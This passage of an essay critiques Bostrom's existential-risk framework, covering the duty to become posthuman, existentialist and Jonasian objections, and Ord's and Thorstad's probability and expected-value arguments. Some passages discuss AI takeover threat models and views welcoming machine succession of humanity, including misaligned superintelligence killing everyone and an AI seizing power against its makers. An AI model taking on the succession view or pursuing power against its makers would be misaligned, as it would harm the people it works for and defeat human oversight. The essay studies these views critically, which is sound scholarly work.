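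Their second reply is better. Brassier judges every moment of the universe from its last one, and he gives no good reason for doing so. His argument may well show that the world doesn't depend on minds, but things can still have meaning for the minds that exist now, just as a meal still feeds someone who will be hungry tomorrow. Thomas Nagel made a similar point in 1971, arguing that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same token that fact doesn't matter now.

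Schuster and Woods also use the eventual death of the Sun to criticize existential-risk researchers, who they say either ignore this inevitable end or choose an earlier date to worry about without saying so. This is unfair to Bostrom, whose 2013 definition counts extinction as an existential risk only when it is premature, which is consistent with accepting that humanity will eventually end.

Schuster and Woods would prefer, for political purposes, an arbitrary middle-length horizon, such as the hundred thousand years of Michael Madsen's documentary *Into Eternity*, about a Finnish store for nuclear waste that must stay sealed for that long. Such a horizon would discourage plans that depend on colonising galaxies, but it would do less to change the case against extinction. At 100 million births a year, fewer than today, ten trillion people would be born in a hundred thousand years. That is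 a thousandth of Bostrom's most cautious estimate, but still more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

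## Whether humanity has a duty to become posthuman

Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, humanity has suffered a disaster if it can never become more than it is now, however well it lives. Schuster and Woods object in *Endgame Philosophy* that this turns posthuman futures from a possibility into an obligation.

The obligation comes from combining that definition with maxipok. If a posthuman condition is part of humanity's potential, people who act for humanity's sake should keep it possible and eventually help bring it about.

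A duty to become posthuman would fall on humanity as a whole, whereas Bostrom defends "morphological freedom", which leaves individuals to decide which enhancements to use on themselves. Schuster and Woods reply in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* that "widely available" doesn't mean free, universal or consensual. The worry about consent is realistic. If most surgeons took a drug that steadied their hands, a surgeon who refused it might soon be unable to get a job at any hospital.

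### Four futures and technological arrest

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorts long-term scenarios into four families. In extinction, humans die out and leave no successors. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds without getting far beyond its present level. In a plateau, technology stays roughly where it is, or improves for a while and then levels off for good. In posthumanity, the conditions of life change radically.

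Bostrom thinks the two middle futures, recurrent collapse and plateau, are unlikely to last. If each cycle of collapse and recovery had a 10 per cent chance of ending in either extinction or a breakthrough, only about one civilisation in 200 would still be cycling after 50 rounds. A plateau is slightly more durable, but something has to prevent further progress. The laws of physics don't seem to rule out a posthuman condition, but it could simply be too difficult to reach, a case Bostrom called "technological arrest" in 2002. By 2009 he doubted this would happen, because every route (biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI) would have to face a barrier that nobody could break down into manageable steps.

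The remaining possibility is a decision to stop, which would have to bind every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that the tools for enforcing it, such as global surveillance or mind control, might change human life so much that the result would itself be posthuman.

Schuster and Woods use "technological arrest" to mean any failure to become posthuman, and they reasonably ask what is so bad about staying as we are. But Bostrom's own term covers people who try and fail. His 2002 example of a deliberate halt involves a world government that no one can overthrow. He says very little about a species that is content as it is and freely chooses not to change, mainly because he doesn't expect one to exist.

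Schuster and Woods also say that Bostrom considers only posthumanity a worthy objective. *The Future of Humanity* doesn't support this, because it is an essay in forecasting. Bostrom avoids the word "progress" there because more technology need not make things better, and he warns in a caption that "up" on his graph is not necessarily "better". The value judgement comes from his papers on existential risk. Schuster and Woods's objection to the metaphor of a plateau is better. They recall the story that Picasso said, after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, "we have invented nothing". A society could stop advancing technically and still produce new art, friendships and political ideas.

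### What counts as posthuman

*The Future of Humanity* calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

- a population of more than a trillion people
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum in a large fraction of the population
- near-complete control, for most people most of the time, over what their senses receive
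- psychological suffering that has become rare
- any other change of similar size or depth

Bostrom counts a condition as posthuman if it meets any one of the criteria on his list, but Schuster and Woods treat the criteria as joint requirements. In their paraphrase, humans "would plateau" if they could not live substantially longer, remove most causes of suffering and raise their cognitive abilities beyond the present maximum. By Bostrom's criteria, a trillion people with ordinary bodies and lifespans would be living in a posthuman condition, and so would a much smaller population that had made depression and despair rare. Stopping ageing would also be enough, because Bostrom calculates that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average.

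Bostrom points out that his 2009 definition, unlike some others, doesn't require anyone to modify human nature directly. Schuster and Woods write that the idea of "merely remaining human" as an existential threat "boggles the human mind", but people could meet the 2009 definition while remaining human. Their complaint fits the 2002 paper much better, where "posthumanity" means a society of enhanced beings. Bostrom is partly to blame for the confusion because he used the same word for both ideas.

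### "Letter from Utopia"

Bostrom's most emotional case for a posthuman future is "Letter from Utopia", a short piece of fiction published in 2008 and revised since. Its fictional writer is a possible future self of the reader, and also speaks for children not yet born and artificial persons that humans might create, all of whom depend on people alive today to bring them into existence.

In the letter, a future self asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss and how quickly ordinary life covered it with "soot". Utopia, the future self says, is as far beyond that moment as the Sun is beyond the word "sun" written in yellow ink, and reaching it takes three transformations. The first is to secure life, because the body is "a deathtrap", by curing disease and ageing and eventually moving minds to more durable media. The second is to expand cognition, since humans may lack the senses for whole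 arts, as a deaf world would lack music. The third is to raise well-being by changing the parts of the brain that produce suffering. Near the end, the future self begs for help in coming into existence and defines guilt as the knowledge that Utopia could have come sooner.

That last line comes close to stating a duty. It also assumes that possible people can be let down as if they already existed, which many philosophers reject. But the letter is more careful than its reputation suggests. Its writer offers no blueprint, fears that the pursuit of Utopia will bring out the worst in people, and advises them to go easy on redesigning their emotions until they are wise enough to do it well.

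### The objection from finitude

Schuster and Woods's deepest objection is that a posthuman future would destroy the thing it was meant to save. They base this on Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger thought that people find themselves already involved with tools, tasks and other people that matter to them, rather than starting as detached minds who observe neutral objects and then decide which ones to value. He called this involvement "care" and tied it to each person's limited time. Someone with a limited life has to choose one career or city over others, and the choice is serious because she can't have them all.

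Simone de Beauvoir adds that existence is ambiguous. A person is both a free subject with plans and a body that other people can see, help or injure, and no theory can reduce either side to the other. Emmanuel Levinas held that a being without anxiety would have to be infinite, and that the idea of such a being contradicts itself. Schuster and Woods conclude that Bostrom wants to "de-existentialize" humanity by keeping love, projects and freedom while discarding the exposure to loss on which they depend. They compare this to playing chess against a program that always wins, which may no longer be a game.

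The hero of Beauvoir's novel *All Men Are Mortal* (1946) drinks an elixir of immortality and after several centuries can no longer care about anyone, because he can't risk anything for them.

This is a strong argument against making people invulnerable, but Bostrom's criteria don't require that. A population with the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about one in a thousand a year on his figures, would lose roughly four in ten of its members over 500 years. They could still be killed on the way to work, and they would still outlive people they loved. Even in "Letter from Utopia", death is the darkness that "ultimately surrounds all life". History also counts against a simple link between danger and care, since parents in countries where almost every child survives don't seem to love their children less than parents did when a third of children died.

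The objection is stronger against backup copies, which Bostrom expects uploaded minds to keep. If a friend could be restored tomorrow from last night's file, her drowning today would matter much less. Her death would be a different kind of loss, although she might think having a backup was worth that change.

Schuster and Woods don't claim that dependence is always good. They cite María Puig de la Bellacasa, a theorist of care, who writes that caring can be awful and oppressive. They also report a poll by Anders Sandberg, who found many transhumanists looking for meaning in an openly existentialist spirit. Schuster and Woods call it self-defeating to use the existential condition to escape it. That seems hasty, because people can use a limited freedom to reduce some of its limits, as they do when they give up smoking. A review for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective finds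 the existentialist critique of Bostrom fruitful, even though it regards the shared word "existential" as a coincidence.

### Jonas and the duty to keep duties possible

Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, offers an objection that doesn't depend on praising mortality. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) observes that older moral theories assumed that the human condition was fixed and that human action had a short reach. Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering invalidated both assumptions. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to future generations to ensure that there continues to be a world fit for human beings and "a mankind worthy of the human name" to live in it.

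Jonas reasons that evolution has produced creatures who can take responsibility for something other than themselves, and that their first responsibility is to keep that capacity in the world. As Schuster and Woods put it, humans ought to preserve the ability to have oughts. This doesn't require people to make their descendants happy, brilliant or perfect. Jonas says that people can be responsible only for what can change and perish, and he warns of an "automatic utopianism" in which technology carries people towards a perfected state that nobody chose.

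Jonas would therefore accept the part of Bostrom's definition of existential risk that concerns extinction, but not the part that concerns lost potential. He forbids risking the indefinite continuation of humanity on Earth as firmly as anyone in existential-risk research. But he sees no duty to realise humanity's full potential, so he would not call a plateau a disaster if people were still capable of responsibility. His position shows that someone can think extinction uniquely bad without accepting any transhumanist premise.

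The argument has gaps, because the existence of a capacity doesn't obviously create a duty to preserve it, and "worthy of the human name" is as open to dispute as Bostrom's "desirable". On Schuster and Woods's reading, Jonas also wants to ban permanent existential decisions on behalf of future generations. That would forbid one generation from engineering the capacity for responsibility out of its children, but it would also forbid a world government from permanently outlawing enhancement.

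In his 2013 paper, Bostrom similarly admits that we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and recommends preserving and improving humanity's ability to recognise value and act on it. If that is the aim, a generation that puts off becoming posthuman does nothing wrong, as long as the next one can still choose.

### Hayles and the body

*How We Became Posthuman*, by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, attacks an assumption behind the most ambitious route to a posthuman future, that a mind can be separated from its body. She begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 imagined a robot surgeon transferring a person's mind into a computer while cutting the brain away layer by layer. She asks how intelligent people came to find this plausible.

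Hayles offers a historical explanation for why people began to think of the mind as a pattern that merely happens to be in a body. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by how improbable the message is, and deliberately ignored meaning. One toss of a fair coin carries one bit, whether it decides who kicks off or who goes to prison. This was the right choice for designing telephone networks, but scientists extended the idea to brains and societies at the Macy conferences, the 1946–1953 meetings that shaped cybernetics. The British researcher Donald MacKay proposed a rival theory in which information included its effect on the person who received it, but that was much harder to measure, and Shannon's theory prevailed. Hayles argues that people then mistook a useful abstraction for a discovery about the world.

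N. Katherine Hayles argues that information always exists in some physical medium and that human thought is shaped by the body it developed in. She doesn't reject technology, and hopes for a posthuman that "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being".

Bostrom's procedure for uploading a mind is a good test of Hayles's argument. Engineers would slice and scan a preserved brain, use software to reconstruct its network of neurons, and run the network on a computer. He believes the result would keep the person's memory and personality, and could live in a robot body or in virtual reality. He can agree with Hayles that every mind needs a medium, because a computer is one. They disagree about how much of the original must be copied. Mood depends on hormones, the gut and the heart as well as on neurons, so a copy of the neural network alone might behave like someone with a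 serious illness. If engineers simulated the rest of the body too, Hayles's history would give no reason to expect failure, but the mind would still have a body, in simulated form.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman ways of living would be extremely worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be good for human beings. He considers three grounds for doubting the second claim, which are personal identity, commitments to particular people or projects, and attachment to a way of life. Personal identity is a problem because even a perfect copy of someone might not be the same person. All three grounds are close to existentialist concerns. A reader could accept both claims, and the rest of the essay, and still deny that anyone has a duty to become posthuman.

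### Højme on maxipok and universal values

In *Whose Survival?* (2019), the philosopher Højme attacks the reasoning behind the duty. He relies on *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944), in which Adorno and Max Horkheimer argued that the Enlightenment set out to free people from myth but created new myths. In their account, people who fear whatever they don't understand try to bring everything under one system of knowledge. Mathematics then becomes an authority that nobody may question, they argue, and people stop seeing anything that doesn't fit the system.

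Højme finds this pattern in Bostrom three times. Bostrom presents maxipok as a rule of thumb but uses it to dismiss other causes as inefficient, and Højme suspects that the modest label is a "ruse" to deflect criticism. The rule always puts reducing existential risk first because of what Højme calls Parfitian population ethics, in which the huge number of possible future people outweighs any present concern. Bostrom also assumes that "Earth-originating intelligent life" has common values, although its future members may be nothing like us.

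Højme overstates the second point. He takes Parfit's comparison to imply that extinction is infinitely worse than the death of nearly everyone, but Parfit said only that the difference was very much greater. Calling a calculation mythical also doesn't show where it goes wrong. But Højme is right that the priority depends on the population ethics and can't be called universally valid if someone rejects that premise.

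Højme's question about values is harder to answer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom admits that most philosophers must be wrong about ethics, since no theory has majority support among them. He suggests letting a superintelligence work out what people would want on reflection, and having humans review its answer before acting on it. Højme objects that the reviewers will disagree just as people do now, so the problem will remain unsolved. He underrates the review, since people who can't agree on the best future might still agree to veto a monstrous one. But their disagreement does mean that nobody can yet say which developments are desirable, and so which failures would count as disasters.

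Højme ends with the philosopher Judith Butler's idea of a "grievable" life, one whose end others would recognize as a loss. The lives of people without secure food, shelter or anyone to help them in a crisis are often not grievable in this sense. "Letter from Utopia" seems odd by comparison, since it is meant to make readers feel for people who may never exist.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (*Ethics*, 2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord offer a general reply to people who think enhancement would make life worse. They point out that people often prefer the status quo only because it is familiar. Their test applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that raising it and lowering it would both be bad overall needs to explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. Without such an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

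Average life expectancy worldwide is now about 73 years. A critic who says that a life of 150 years would be shallow or tedious, but who agrees with nearly everyone that we shouldn't reduce the average to 40, has to explain why something close to 73 is right. History makes that difficult. *The Future of Humanity* estimates that people now live perhaps three times as long as their Pleistocene ancestors, and few would want to reverse the change.

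The critic can answer that changing the human lifespan would itself be disruptive, because people have built pensions, careers and families around lives of a certain length. Bostrom and Ord address this objection with the double reversal test. In it, pollution is about to shorten everyone's life by 20 years, and doctors introduce a treatment that exactly offsets the loss. When the pollution clears years later, people who keep taking the treatment will live 20 years longer than they did before the pollution. Few would want to withdraw it to return lives to their former length, which suggests that the former length had no special value.

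A critic could meet the test's challenge by showing that the harms of longer lives outweigh the benefits. Longer lives might, for example, keep dictators in power or leave the young waiting for jobs. An existentialist can also reply that she never defended a particular number of years. She claims that a life needs an end, and having an end is not a matter of degree. This seems right, but it gives her an objection only to immortality, not to living for 500 years.

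The test can't establish a duty either. It may show that a longer life would be better, but missing out on an improvement is often not a catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom offers a reason that considers only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, mainly ageing. The analogy makes the gamble easier to understand, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and a few companies would be exposing everyone to the risk without it.

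### Brassier on accepting what is given

Ray Brassier raises a similar challenge from the political left. He advocates a "Left Prometheanism" in which people would use technology to remake the human condition for the sake of justice. Critics of such projects often appeal to a fragile balance between what humans make and what they are given, though people once regarded smallpox as given too. Brassier asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as given.

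Schuster and Woods concede that nature need not remain untouched and that humans have always depended on tools, microbes and other animals. But they deny that reason obliges people to remake themselves, and they doubt that the powers Brassier wants would stay under collective control. A technology strong enough to change the human condition might also make the change impossible to undo. They hold that the capacity to revise what is given and what is made must never become "something unrevisable".

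That rule is more persuasive than the argument from finitude because it doesn't depend on a claim about the value of death. It also permits many enhancements, such as drugs that people can stop taking, though it may rule out genetic edits that every later generation inherits. Schuster and Woods even say that they could welcome some ways of living with some kinds of superintelligence. They reject the duty to become posthuman and the irreversible leap, but leave open whether people may change.

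### "Desirable" development and *Deep Utopia*

The word "desirable" in Bostrom's 2013 definition can accommodate all of these objections. If the existentialists are right that a life without finitude would be empty, such a life isn't desirable and missing it is no disaster. The definition is neutral up to that point, but it becomes less so when Bostrom counts never reaching technological maturity as permanent stagnation.

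Maturity, however, concerns what a civilisation can do, and *The Future of Humanity* notes that having a capability doesn't mean using it. Most members of a mature society could choose to grow old even if the society knew how to stop ageing. On this reading, humanity has a duty only to gain the ability to become posthuman. Jonas would reply that abilities rarely stay unused for long, which is what he meant by automatic utopianism.

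Longtermists also disagree about how much matters besides existential risk. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the view that longtermists should work only on existential risk, though it describes this as a natural thought and quotes Bostrom's remark that for certain utilitarians reducing such risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". It argues that futures in which humanity survives can differ enormously in value. If so, reaching technological maturity does not guarantee a good outcome.

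In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom finally takes up the question his critics say he avoids. *A Solved World*, Arena Magazine's review of the book, describes its central scenario as a "plastic" utopia, in which perfectly aligned AI has solved every technical problem and people can alter their surroundings, bodies, emotions and even desires at will. Bostrom saw that this would threaten the purpose of other activities as well as jobs. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could install the knowledge, and a robot might raise children better than their parents could.

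He answers that several goods might survive: pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, artificial purposes, and ties to a culture and to other people. An artificial purpose is a goal people adopt to have something to strive for, as players do in a game. This is a fair reply to Schuster and Woods on chess, since programs have been unbeatable for years and millions of people still play one another as anxiously as ever. But he concedes that purposes arising from real need, such as curing a sick child, could become scarce, and an existentialist would say that those mattered most.

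According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom has said in recent interviews that lasting technological stagnation would be only slightly preferable to extinction. His concession makes this view look too confident. If it is an open question how much purpose life would have in a solved world, it is hard to be sure that life in an unsolved one is nearly as bad as everyone's death.

### Machines as successors

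Some people in AI go further than Bostrom and welcome a future in which machines take over from humans. The critic Adam Kirsch treats such hopes as part of a wider "revolt against humanity". According to Aeon, he expects the revolt to have major consequences even if its prophecies fail, because disappointed prophecies also gave rise to Christianity and Communism.

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued that succession by digital minds or augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no single body governs humanity or speaks for it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power over time. He also suggested that people could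 take pride in such minds as their offspring. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't show that it should happen or that people should take pride in their successors.

In June 2025 the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco on the "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so valuable that one would gladly let it determine the future instead of humanity. That same month, the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes.

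Torres regards all this as a form of "pro-extinctionism." In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears, from final extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors. Many transhumanists and longtermists fear only final extinction. Torres argues that their disagreement with the enthusiasts for succession is mostly about which posthumans should replace us, and that neither side cares much whether *Homo sapiens* survives.

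The charge fits Bostrom's definition, which concerns the survival of intelligent life from Earth, whatever its species. It is much less fair to the people who work to prevent extinction by AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present methods give engineers no reliable control over what a superintelligence would want, and that it would probably kill everyone in pursuit of goals that nobody, human or machine, has reason to value. They would not consider that a succession worth having. However, Yudkowsky has long hoped for a transhuman future, so Torres can answer that Yudkowsky's opposition depends on the quality of the successor.

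Other researchers object to replacing humanity, however impressive its successors might be, because people now alive have a right not to be killed or pushed aside. This argument doesn't require estimating future value or defining posthumanity. Consent also appears in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Sutton's argument starts from the premise that no body exists that could enforce such a ban.

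## Probability estimates and expected value

Whether to ban superintelligence or hurry to build it depends partly on how likely it is to end in disaster. Existential-risk writers have estimated the probability of this and other dangers. They have also multiplied small probabilities by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and concluded that even a slight reduction in risk is worth more than almost any other use of money. In "Probability and Speculation", the second chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods complain that talk of probability in this field mostly leads to more speculation. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the multiplication itself, using the same mathematics as the existential-risk writers.

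### Ranking without calculation

*Endgame Philosophy* cites Bostrom's 2002 list of "bangs" as an example. Bostrom ranks the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we unknowingly live third, just above a badly programmed superintelligence. Natural pandemics, asteroid impacts and runaway global warming come at the bottom. Schuster and Woods, writing after the arrival of COVID-19, find it curious that pandemics rank so low, but that order makes sense under Bostrom's definition. The simulation's rank is easier to criticise. Listing it alongside nuclear war makes the two look like the same kind of estimate, although historians can count near misses with nuclear weapons, while the simulation is ranked on the basis of a philosophical argument about what advanced civilisations would do with their computers.

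Schuster and Woods like the openness to strange scenarios, but they think the mixture makes urgent and likely dangers harder to identify. Grba (2025), an artist and researcher in Belgrade, argues that speculative thinking about AI now influences computer science, drives industry practice and contributes to the academic study of existential hazards. If he is right, speculation can have practical effects long before anyone has tested it.

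Bostrom does give one overall figure in the 2002 paper, where he wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this his subjective opinion and didn't derive it from the items on his list, so Schuster and Woods are still right that no calculation follows.

A ranking also fails to separate the unlikely from the impossible. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal compares two guesses. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it can't be as small as Vatican City's, or they would have heard, which limits how wrong the guess can be. A guess at the probability of human extinction from bioterrorism by 2050 has no such limit. There is even a chance that a person will quantum-teleport several kilometres, but it is too small for anyone to write the number out. So when a writer says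 that nobody can rule out some route to extinction, the true probability might be one in ten or effectively nothing. That uncertainty does little harm if the only aim is to list things worth investigating, but it matters a great deal when someone multiplies the probability by the value at stake to calculate an expected value.

### Ord's table

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives his personal numerical estimates of the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

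| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| *All natural risks* | *1 in 10,000* |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change, nuclear war and environmental damage of other kinds | 1 in 1,000 for each of the three |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
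| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| *Total* | *1 in 6* |

AI contributes more than half of Ord's total risk estimate. Together with engineered pandemics and the "other" and "unforeseen" categories, it contributes about 98 per cent. The evidence is better for natural risks, which contribute very little. Astronomers have counted asteroids and craters, and humanity's long survival limits how dangerous nature can be, but there is no comparable record for a superintelligence. Ord also puts the risk from unforeseen dangers at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war.

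Ord warns readers not to take the numbers in the table as "completely objective" or precise. He says they should show the right order of magnitude, but each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means anything from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a largely admiring post from 2020, finds even this surprisingly confident. He suspects that someone could research the question for years and still be unsure of the order of magnitude. A reader replied that a factor of three is roughly what one gets by rounding to the nearest power of ten, since the square root of ten is about 3.16. This may explain where Ord got his margin, but it isn't evidence that the margin is wide enough.

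Aird also couldn't tell whether the AI row covers only a system that seizes power against its makers' wishes, or also one that obeys a tyrant or upsets the balance between nuclear powers as a side effect. If Ord meant only the first, the total risk from AI is higher than one in ten.

Still, Aird welcomes the table because it lets readers who disagree with Ord find which estimates they dispute. He worries that people will anchor on the figures and forget the caveats. Something like this happens in the interview with The Good Robot, where Woods mentions a one in six chance that AI will drive humans extinct this century. One in six is Ord's estimate for all hazards combined, and it includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

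A more modest way to read Ord's figures is as a ranking. The exact figure for asteroids, one in a million, then matters less than the fact that it is far below the figure for engineered diseases. This is a reasonable way to use educated guesses, but the best-known argument for putting existential risk first depends on multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the value of what would be lost, which can't be done with a ranking alone.

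### Bostrom's sum

The argument appears in Bostrom's 2013 paper and has three steps.

1. Suppose a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life or, at a hundred years each, 10<sup>16</sup> lives.
2. Suppose some action lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. That is 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one in a hundred million.
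3. Multiply the two. The action saves 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred million.

Including space settlement and digital minds makes the result far larger. Bostrom's higher estimate is that there could be 10<sup>52</sup> lives. If that estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and the action lowers the risk by only a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, the expected gain is still 10<sup>30</sup> lives. Greaves writes more cautiously that even a tiny reduction "could plausibly score very highly in terms of expected value".

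This calculation doesn't use the current level of risk, so it doesn't depend on Ord's estimate of one in six. The reduction in the second step is an illustration. Bostrom doesn't name a programme that would achieve it, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure such a small effect. A conference on engineered viruses might lower the risk by one in a hundred million by alerting governments, or raise it by the same amount by giving a would-be attacker an idea. If nobody knows whether an action raises or lowers the risk, multiplying its effect by a huge number doesn't show whether its expected value is positive or negative.

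The argument depends mostly on the move from the first step to the third, where Bostrom credits the action with a share of all 10<sup>16</sup> lives. That credit requires counting people who may never be born, as in Parfit's comparison of the two wars, and assuming that they will live if humanity escapes this one catastrophe.

Woods's complaint in the interview that an imagined extinction can "rewrite the significance of history" applies directly here. About a hundred billion people have ever been born, which is one hundred-thousandth of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

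### Thorstad's objection

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument nearly everything that Bostrom's critics usually reject. He assumes that the value of lives can be added together, that future people count fully, and that actions should be ranked by expected value. He asks how long the future would last if the pessimists were right about the danger, using a model that Ord himself devised with Thomas Adamczewski.

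Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century, and suppose that neither ever changes. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

If *r* is one in six, this comes to 5*v*, so the whole future is worth five centuries, because humanity probably won't last much longer than that. If *r* is one in a thousand, the future is worth 999 centuries. A high estimate of risk therefore implies a shorter expected future, with less value to save.

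If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all later ones, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Because the gain doesn't depend on *r*, halving the risk from 20 per cent to 10 is worth as much as halving it from 2 per cent to 1. Removing all of this century's risk gains only *v*, the value of one extra century.

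With Bostrom's figure of a billion people who each live a hundred years, *v* in this model is a billion lives. If the risk stays at one in six per century, lowering it by one in a hundred million for a single century saves 60 lives in expectation, compared with a hundred million in Bostrom's calculation. The model matches his result only if the risk is around one in ten million per century, which is a thousandth of Ord's estimate for natural hazards alone.

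Thorstad tries several changes that might restore the larger figure. Future centuries could be worth more than ours, with more people living better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the gain becomes *fv*/*r*. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is then worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries, but it would be worth nearly 50,000 if the risk started at only 0.2 per cent. Growth therefore raises the value of cutting risk much more for optimists, who think the risk is low, than for pessimists. Thorstad also considers lowering the risk in every future century at once. With risk at 20 per cent, a permanent cut of a tenth gains five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths gains 45 centuries.

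Preventing extinction would still be important. If everyone now alive faced a one in six chance of dying in such a catastrophe, cutting that chance by a tenth would save more than 130 million of them in expectation. But Thorstad undermines the claim that reducing this risk does astronomically more good than supporting other good causes. An action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth, for instance, may do less good than lifting a few people out of poverty.

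### Whether the danger will pass

The expected value becomes very large again if the model assumes that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through such a "time of perils" after they acquire dangerous technology and before they learn to control it. On this assumption, getting humanity through the next century or two would secure an extremely long future.

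Thorstad calculates the value, in multiples of *v*, of cutting this century's risk by one tenth, assuming that risk is 20 per cent per century until the perils end.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

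The table contains large numbers only in the lower left, where the perilous period is short and the safety that follows is nearly complete. Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments give reason to expect both.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds this short on detail. He considers unity, one of the virtues Ord hopes humanity will acquire. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people started acting for all of them, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so it might take extinction at most twenty times as seriously. He thinks the pessimist needs a far bigger change than that.

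Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but on Ord's own figures natural hazards make up a tiny part of the danger.

Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2020 adapted a standard model of economic growth. Society divides its workers between producing consumer goods (C) and producing safety (H), and the level of existential risk at any moment is:

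risk = δ C<sup>ε</sup> H<sup>−β</sup>

The constants ε and β set how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety lowers it. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, and their lives become more worth protecting. A society that divides its labour in the best way will therefore move people into safety work, and under a range of assumptions the risk eventually falls towards zero.

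Thorstad replies that pessimists blame most of the danger on technology, which helps both sectors, rather than on consumption. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord is wary of building one for that reason. The result also holds only if societies divide their resources in the best way, and pessimists complain that governments badly underfund safety.

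He leaves aside, as too large for the paper, the argument that a superintelligence with good aims and enough power might manage all the other dangers for us. The same hope lay behind Bostrom's comparison of state risks and step risks. Such a superintelligence would shorten the period of peril, but the case for a vast future would then depend on a favourable forecast about the technology that contributes most to Ord's total risk estimate.

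An easier reply for defenders of the large sum is that we needn't be confident the danger will pass. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that the risk will drop next century to one in ten million and stay there, the expected value is still a hundredth of Bostrom's sum, or a million lives. The mathematics is correct, and under uncertainty the most optimistic scenario contributes nearly all of the expected value. But the 1 per cent is a guess. Someone who guesses one in a billion instead will get a completely different answer, and it isn't obvious what evidence would settle the matter. The analytic philosophers in this debate therefore face the same question that Schuster and Woods ask about where the numbers come from.

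### How people arrive at the numbers

S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox survey the methods in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. Some researchers use philosophical argument alone, and others poll experts or build simplified models. Engineers draw fault trees, which split a disaster into the smaller failures that would have to come first and give each a probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that no single method is best, and that researchers often keep citing figures from poor applications of a method when better ones are available. They want researchers to borrow from conservation biologists, who have careful procedures for questioning experts, and from intelligence analysts, who have learnt to forecast near-term events with some success.

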